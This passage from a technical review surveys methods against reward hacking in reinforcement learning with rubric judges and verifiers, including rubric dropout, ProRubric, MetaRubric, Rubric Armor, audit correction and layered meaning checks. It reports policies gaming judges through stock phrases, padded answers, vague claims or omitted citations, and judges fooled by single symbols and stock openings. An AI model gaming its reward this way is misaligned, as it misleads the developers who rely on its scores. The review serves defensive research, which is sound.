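Rubric dropout addresses a different problem, a policy's reliance on a few criteria that are always present. Yang and colleagues developed the method, which randomly drops about 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step. All answers to the same question lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The judge already grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

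Suppose an answer scores 6 points above its group's average and each criterion has a 50% chance of removal. The expected lead is then 3 points, whether the original lead came from one criterion worth 6 points or six worth 1 point each. But the variance is 9 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than an answer that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition for why dropout might work.

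They track the proxy-gold gap, which is the training judge's score minus a stronger judge's score, and the overclaim fraction, which is the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects. If a rubric has ten equal criteria, and the training judge credits seven while the stronger judge credits four of those seven, both measures are 30%. If the stronger judge also credits a criterion that the training judge rejected, the gap falls to 20% but the overclaim fraction stays at 30%.

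These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over steps 400 to 600 except for the best score:

| Subject and dropout | Best score from stronger judge | Later score from stronger judge | Gap (points) | Overclaim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| Medicine, about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| Science, about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

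Dropout mainly slowed the decline that followed the best score. In science, the policy still lost 16.4 points by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have worked better than continuing to train with dropout, but finding that point requires the stronger judge. At least one dropout rate helped for every subject and model size, although a rate of 60% did slightly worse than none in medicine. These results come from one run per condition.

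Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same thing, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes both only a quarter of the time. Dropping them together removes that reward half of the time, and this improved the results further in both subjects. Giving more weight to criteria on which a policy's answers differed made the results worse, with a later medical score of 27.0%.

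### Requiring related criteria to hold together

Random dropout leaves the weighted sum in place, so easy criteria can still make up for a missed decision. *ProRubric*, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, groups the criteria into two to five stages of a task, such as ruling out emergencies and choosing treatment. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Here is an invented rubric for a parent whose baby has a fever:

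| Group | Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Asks the baby's age | 2 | Met | Met |
| Urgency | Lists danger signs | 2 | Met | Met |
| Urgency | Says to seek urgent care if the baby is under three months | 6 | Not met | Met |
| Home care | Recommends fluids | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Home care | Recommends light clothing | 3 | Met | Not met |

Under the ordinary weighted sum, both answers score 10/16, or 0.63. With grouping, Answer A gets only the 6 points for home care, or 0.38, while Answer B still scores 0.63. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Grouping happens once for each prompt, before training.

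For Qwen3-4B, *ProRubric* raised the score on the physicians' separate criteria for key decisions from 26.0 under ordinary rubric training to 36.8, and the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 32.1 to 35.0. The repair is incomplete, since the untrained model scored 54.1 on the key decisions. Points from one group of criteria can still offset points lost in another, and answers grew from about 3,000 to 9,800 characters.

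Strict grouping may not be necessary. When the judge read the original list and gave one overall score, the trained model scored 36.7 on key decisions, almost the same as with *ProRubric*. In science, though, that approach recovered at most 3.2 points, while *ProRubric* recovered 7.5. Groups can also be too large. When the researchers put all the medical criteria into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of answers, so GRPO had nothing to learn from those sets.

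Fine-tuning on example answers, without reinforcement learning, scored 66.3 on the key decisions and slightly higher than *ProRubric* on HealthBench. It did worse on multiple-choice questions in medicine and science, so it is not a general replacement, but developers of medical models should include it in their comparisons.

### Revising the rubric and asking for evidence

Grouping does not help if the judge credits content that isn't there. Fan and Yoon found that judges often do this. They have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's final score is the lowest of the three. An answer that never asks where a patient lives could score 0.9 for satisfaction but still get a final score of zero, because it scores zero for presence.

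Their method, *MetaRubric*, also changes the rubric as the policy learns. After each stage of training, it gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy often fails and rewrites ambiguous ones. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". Each rewrite must preserve the original requirement and improve agreement with a panel of reference judges on separate answers. Another reward depends on whether a small language model can answer factual questions using only the policy's response.

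PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, has known answers of yes, no or maybe:

| Policy | GRPO with a fixed judge (%) | Best variant of GRPO (%) | *MetaRubric* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

Most of the large gains over plain GRPO came from changing the training algorithm. Each configuration was run only once, so *MetaRubric*'s lead of 0.2 to 1.8 points over the best variant could be due to chance. On HealthBench-Hard, removing the evidence checks lowered the accuracy score by 1.22 points, while freezing both the wording and the weights lowered it by 3.17. A new policy trained on the final rubric alone scored 9.04, compared with 13.02 for the full method and 8.83 before training. The timing of the revisions may therefore matter, because criteria that suit a policy late in training may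 do little to improve one early in training.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for weaknesses in the rubric before training begins. One language model writes a deliberately poor answer that meets every criterion, and another confirms the defect. A third revises the rubric, and the revision has to lower the poor answer's score and pass a review. In one example, the original rubric accepted an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The process runs for up to seven rounds, which adds model calls for every prompt.

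The revised rubrics identified the better of two answers in 77.1% of cases on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the first model described possible defects without writing an answer that had them. The benefit for trained policies varied. Training with the revised rubrics instead of the originals raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.2% to 24.3%, but raised that of Qwen3-4B only from 41.7% to 42.4%.

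### Correcting a verifier with audits

Developers can repair a verifier if they know its fault, as in the experiment that rewarded rules about trains only if they also worked on renamed copies. If they do not know the fault, they need information that the verifier's verdicts cannot provide. Moya and colleagues proved this limit and therefore add audits, which show whether an accepted response is correct.

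Moya and colleagues' method, projected audit correction, uses these labels to add a second adjustment to each training update, which moves the policy away from accepted errors but not from correct responses. The method targets the probability of accepted errors, not their share of accepted responses, because that share can fall even as accepted errors become more common. For example, if the probability of a correct response rises from 0.40 to 0.75 and that of an accepted error rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the share of errors falls from 20% to 17%.

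The correction must lower the probability of accepted errors by more than the verifier's reward raises it. If the reward alone would raise that probability by 0.03 over some short period and the correction would lower it by 0.02, accepted errors still become more common. The guarantee also applies only to the policy at that moment, so a correction that is strong enough now may be too weak later.

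Moya and colleagues first tested the method on contextual bandits, simple problems in which a policy chooses one action for each input and immediately receives a reward. The correction reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses. In a language model, reward had risen while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the decline in correctness. The method worked with audits of only some responses. However, the audits always gave the true label. This is realistic for arithmetic but not for medical advice or citations, where auditors make mistakes and disagree.

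### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Best evidence outside the reward |
|---|---|---|
| DynaCF | Style cues in preference data | Matched pairs with known labels |
| CausalRM | Cues that nobody has named | Answer keys in mathematics |
| Rubric dropout | Reliance on a few criteria | A stronger judge with the full rubric |
| *ProRubric* | Easy criteria that offset a critical one | Physicians' criteria, applied by a language model |
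| *MetaRubric* | Credit for missing content, and vague criteria | Answer keys in biomedicine |
| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | A language model's comparisons |
| Audit correction | Accepted errors of any kind | True correctness labels |

Most of these remedies address only some faults. Dropout cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote, and a better rubric does not stop a lenient judge from crediting answers that do not meet it. The stronger judge in the dropout experiments also graded with a rubric, so it would have missed any fault that the rubric did not cover. RubricArmor relies on a language model to confirm defects, and a mistaken confirmation can make the rubric worse.

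The evidence for the reward model methods is narrow in another way. RM-Bench varies length and formatting, the main cues that DynaCF's rewrites remove. A reward model could score higher on RM-Bench and still accept invented court cases or overconfident legal advice. The trials with answer keys avoid this problem, but they cover mathematics and short biomedical questions, where developers could often have used the answer key as the reward instead.

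## How to design a check on meaning

When a task has no answer key, developers have to build a check on meaning from programs, language models and human reviewers, all of which make mistakes. Some design choices make the check more reliable, but each has drawbacks.

### Deciding what the check should establish

Developers should state the property that matters before they choose a check, because the same output can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number that meets some condition, and a model has to translate the problem into Lean. A translation that states "the answer is 17" gives a theorem-proving model a definite target, but it also adds a claim that was not in the question. *Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026), a system for such translations, treats translating with an answer and translating without one as separate tasks.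 The system may state an answer only when it has received a solution that contains one.

When models saw only the question, a simpler version of the system inserted an answer in 70.9% of its translations, compared with 2.7% for *Sage*. Among the simpler version's translations that compiled, 48.5% of the inserted answers were false. An outside judge still scored the simpler version higher, at 55.3% compared with 50.3%. The judge was applying a different standard from the developers'. Stating the property to be checked takes little computing, but it takes time from people who know the task.

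The check should then use rules for every requirement that rules can test. In *VERIF*, Peng and colleagues use code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to check everything else, such as style. The code gives a 1 if the response meets every formal requirement, the reasoning model gives a 1 if the response meets all the others, and the reward is the average of the two scores. Training on this reward raised one model's score from 62.0% to 68.6% on FollowBench and from 63.0% to 72.0% on CFBench, two benchmarks that cover many kinds of instruction. Training with only the code or only the reasoning model as the checker worked notably less well.

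The average still gives 0.5 to a response with the right length and format but the wrong content. Multiplying the two scores would give it zero, but there would then be more groups in which every answer receives the same reward, and GRPO can't learn from those groups.

Combining rules with a model can add little training time. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics verifier that consults a small model only when the rules reject an answer. It improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. Another combination gained 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. Rechecking rejected answers recovers correct ones, but it can also let wrong ones pass, and Gupta and Joshi did not report how often that happened.

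### Comparing a claim with its source part by part

A judge that reads a whole sentence at once may overlook one wrong detail among several right ones, just as rubric verifiers often credited compound criteria that an answer met only in part. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), a method for training research agents, therefore instructs its citation verifier to split each claim into its factual parts, including names, numbers, dates and qualifiers. The verifier may use only the source text it receives. A paraphrase counts as support, but a shared topic or a plausible inference does not. The claim scores 2 if the sources support every part, 1 if they support only some and 0 if they support none.

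By these rules, the sentence about the Amazon case would score 1, because the page shows that the case existed and was closed but contradicts the date. A claim with one unsupported detail also scores 1, so the scale does not distinguish missing support from contradiction. 40% of the citation reward depends only on whether the agent retrieved the cited source, so citing an irrelevant page can still earn that part. Zhu and colleagues do not report the verifier's accuracy, and their main comparison is not evidence of it, because both policies trained with the same citation reward.

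Another judge in *Dr.Credit* scores search results and must copy an exact quotation for every match. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, so a model or a person only has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim. That decision is still difficult, because real quotations often support only part of a claim.

Searching the source for each part of a claim reveals what the claim added, but not what it left out. Hirtz and colleagues have a model list the missing, wrong and extra parts of each formal statement. Mohammad and Sheikh use proofs for the same purpose. In their method, a language model writes statements related to the original theorem, and Lean tests which of them follow from the formal version and which imply it.

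Both directions are necessary. For example, a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. A formal version that drops the word "closed" is stronger than the theorem, so it implies everything the theorem does, and a test of consequences alone misses the error. The reverse test catches it because the theorem does not imply the broader version. The function 1/x is continuous between 0 and 1, but not uniformly continuous. Using only one direction lowered the method's F1 score from 0.91 to 0.80. The full method took 26 times as long as checking that the statement compiles, or 8 times as long when software chose the most informative tests first.

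A sentence that cites a page does not have to repeat everything on it, so for citations the reverse comparison is only a check for anything on the page that contradicts or limits the claim.

### Testing the check and auditing what it passes

Matched pairs are a cheap first test of whether a check responds to meaning, but they stay fixed while outputs adapt to the check. The experiments with *Sage* show how quickly a check can become too optimistic. The system corrected its drafts for up to five rounds, and Hirtz and colleagues scored the results with the system's own checker and with an outside judge:

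| Feedback used for corrections | Compiled and passed *Sage*'s checker | Compiled and passed an outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 52.7% |
| Lean's error messages | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Lean's error messages and the checker's criticism | 93.7% | 77.3% |

The checker and the outside judge gave almost the same scores until the system began to use the checker's criticism. Rewriting drafts until the checker accepted them then raised the checker's scores by 19 points and the outside judge's by 2.3, without any model training.

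Developers therefore need to measure a check's errors on the current policy's outputs, and to repeat the measurement as the policy changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. Repaired checks also need new tests. After researchers retrained some judges on the phrases that had fooled them, newly found phrases still produced false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31%. This repeated testing requires a steady supply of new labels.

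Outputs that pass also need a random audit, since errors among them otherwise go unnoticed. If a person examines 100 randomly chosen passes and finds no error, the true error rate among passes is below about 3% with 95% confidence. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) points out that re-examining only the cases where a reviewer disagrees with a label would overstate the reviewer's accuracy, because labels could then change only in the reviewer's favour. Shen, Zhang and Wang, who wrote the paper, rechecked all 90 of their labels and changed 11.

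Random samples are suited to measuring errors, but deliberately chosen samples can be better for repairing them. In one experiment without an answer key, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Zhang audited short Python tasks and identified the weakest test suites. Repairing the worst 18 removed about half of the undeserved reward. Audit labels can also be used to correct the training updates themselves, as in Moya and colleagues' method.

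### One sentence from start to finish

For the Amazon sentence, the property might be that the cited page supports every part of the sentence and contains nothing that contradicts or limits it. A design with five layers could test this:

| Layer | Result for the Amazon sentence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A program opens the link and saves the page's text | Passes | A working link to the wrong page |
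| A program looks for the sentence's dates and numbers in the text | Adds a warning if "February 2024" is missing | A value that the page gives for something else |
| A model splits the sentence into parts and quotes support for each | Fails, because the page gives 3 November as the closing date | A sentence that is accurate but misleading |
| A model looks for passages that contradict or limit the sentence | Would find the same date | Mistakes that both models make |
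| A person audits a random sample of the sentences that passed | Not needed unless the models missed the date | Errors outside the sample |

The program that looks for values should not be the only check. A page can express a date in other words, so a missing value does not prove an error. Finding a value does not prove support either, since "February 2024" might be the date the page was last updated.

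The support model checks three parts of the claim: that there was a British competition case on Amazon, that it closed, and that it closed in February 2024. Only the third part fails. The model has to quote a passage for each part, and a program confirms that the quotations are exact.

Now suppose the sentence gave the right date and reported that the regulator had closed the case, but left out the page's statement that Amazon had first promised to change its conduct. The page would support every part of the sentence, but a reader might conclude that the regulator had found nothing to worry about. The search for limiting passages is meant to catch such omissions.

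Developers can test the check's design on matched pairs of sentences before using it. A failing sentence that contains "February 2024" should pass when the date is changed to "3 November", but still fail when it is reworded with the same date.

The programs need almost no compute. The two models add two calls per cited sentence, or 200 for a report with 100 cited sentences. If a person needs five minutes to audit a sentence, a sample of 100 sentences takes more than eight hours.

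If a developer used this design as a training reward, full credit should require support for every part of a claim, and a contradiction should receive no credit. Even then, the model could avoid failing the check by writing vague claims such as "the case has closed", or by leaving out the citation so that the check never runs. The developer would therefore also have to measure how many specific claims the reports contain, and how many of the claims that need a source have one. A claim that matches a wrong or outdated page, like the one behind Copilot's answer about bird flu, passes every layer unless the developer also compares the claim with other sources.

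### How accurate checks on meaning are

The design depends on models recognising differences in meaning, which they often fail to do. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 7,030 theorems paired with formal versions, about three quarters of which contained a planted error. The models judged between 74% and 83% of the versions correctly, but a program that rejected every version would have scored about 75%. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 99.8% of the errors but also rejected almost every faithful version.

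The researchers also used ConsistencyCheck, a set of errors that arose naturally. About a third of its formal versions are wrong, so accepting everything would score about 67%:

| Checker | Verdicts that were right | Wrong versions caught | Rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.0% | 67.7% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9% | 49.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.0% | 87.2% | 55.1% |
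| FormalRx-8B, trained for this task | 70.2% | 65.4% | 54.8% |

GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same accuracy, but Claude missed half of the wrong versions and GPT-5-mini missed a third. FormalRx-8B was slightly better than every general model on the planted errors, which resembled its training data, but it had no advantage here. Naming the type of error was much harder than noticing it, and the best general model had an F1 score of 0.475 at naming.

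The checker in *Sage* was right on 85.7% of ConsistencyCheck and 88.8% of another benchmark, but it agreed with experts on only 71.1% of 45 drafts selected to include many hidden errors.

The proof-based method by Mohammad and Sheikh caught 89.6% of planted errors while rejecting 3% of faithful statements. At the same rate of wrongful rejections, a language model judge caught 63.3%. Checking only that the statement compiled caught 11.4%. The benchmark may favour the proof-based method, because the method's tests target the same four types of error that were planted. On 384 statements that a model had translated, the method's agreement with experts was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with experts was 0.58, and the experts' agreement with one another was 0.81.

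AI code reviewers face a similar task when a patch passes the tests but does not fully fix the problem. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude models 90 patches to Django, all of which had passed the original tests in SWE-bench Verified. By stricter tests and a recheck of every label, 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The reviewers could read the project's code and write and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers:

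| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

Across all the settings, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones. About 17% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark are wrong by the stricter tests. At these average rates, review would lower the share of wrong patches among those accepted from 17% to about 11%.

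The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks. Other strengthened test suites have the same problem. Without those 32 patches, the study does not establish that any of the models does better at high effort than at low effort. When the reviewers rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the defect that the test had found, so most of these rejections were not lucky guesses.

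Judging the quality of research is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, and two scored near chance and one below it, so models are evidently not getting steadily better at this task as AI advances.

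The accuracy a judge needs depends on its use. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the trained policy worse than when it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Most of the checkers of formal statements are less than 92% accurate. These thresholds come from one study and may not apply to other tasks, but they suggest that a check accurate enough to sort outputs for human review may not be accurate enough to serve as a reward.

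### Why adding judges helps less than it seems

One remedy is to take the majority verdict of several judges, but how much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of nine judges is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. If they all err on the same outputs, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and the developer has paid for eight extra verdicts that don't improve accuracy.

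A standard formula expresses how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carried about two effective votes, which by this formula corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Judges may share errors because they learned from similar text, or because some outputs are misleading in ways that affect any model. Karne's pairs of monitors had the same problem.

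Weighting the votes to account for shared errors does not reliably solve this. One such method beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but in the study of nine judges, the methods tested closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Nobody has tested either approach in reinforcement learning. A different kind of evidence, such as running the program or searching for the exact date, may help a developer more than another model that reads the same text.

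### Form checks as a first layer

Adding a check can even increase the number of wrong outputs that a system accepts. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, analyse systems that revise an output until it passes every check. If a new check rejects a right output, the system keeps revising, and a later version may be wrong and still pass. For a fixed sequence of versions, they prove that

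m × w ≤ new share of wrong outputs ≤ w + c × f.

Here w is the share of problems on which the system accepted a wrong output before the change, and c is the share on which it accepted a right one. The new check accepts a fraction m of those wrong outputs and rejects a fraction f of those right ones. Suppose w is 20%, c is 70%, m is one half and f is one tenth. The share of problems with an accepted wrong output could then fall to 10% or rise to 27%.

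If f is zero, the share cannot rise. This is the best argument for using form checks as a first layer, because a check on a necessary requirement rejects no right outputs. For example, a formal statement that Lean cannot read is never a correct translation, so rejecting it is safe. Checks on requirements that are merely usual, such as a particular date format, can reject right outputs.

Form checks also reduce the work for slower checks. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which 61.8% of the best agent's translations of research-level statements compiled and 11.2% had the right meaning. Lean alone could have removed 38% of the translations before any judge read them, but about four fifths of those that compiled would still have been wrong.

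Jana and colleagues first use Lean to check whether the output compiles and whether the proof is complete, and only then check its meaning. Output that does not compile earns a reward of 0.05, and a complete proof of the wrong theorem earns 0.30. The right theorem earns 0.50 with an incomplete proof and at least 0.90 with a complete one. Partial credit for form helps a weak policy start learning, but the policy gains more from stating the right theorem than from completing a proof of the wrong one.

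### Reporting a verifier's errors

Developers who want to reuse a check need to know how it fails, and Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe a verifier in enough detail to reproduce its errors. They propose a reporting protocol, whose main items include these:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The verifier's version and settings | The method of extracting answers can change a mathematics score by up to 10 points |
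| False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training | A verifier's errors can change as the policy changes |
| Results of deliberate attempts to fool a model used as verifier | Single symbols and stock openings raised average false-positive rates to 14.6% for GPT-4o and 80.6% for Llama-3-70B |
| A trusted measure alongside the training reward, for the best and the final version of the policy | Reward can rise while correctness falls |
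| Success in one attempt and in several | In one study, models lost 21.6% of problems and gained 0.7%, while success in one attempt held steady or rose |
| The grader used for the final evaluation | The same training method can score differently under different graders |

The protocol also calls for reporting results from more than one model family and releasing the verifier's verdicts so that others can examine individual mistakes.

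For tasks without an answer key, the error rates are the most expensive item to measure because people have to label outputs at two points in training. The samples need not be large. With 200 outputs that people have judged to be wrong, a measured false-positive rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large change during training, but not to rank two similar verifiers.
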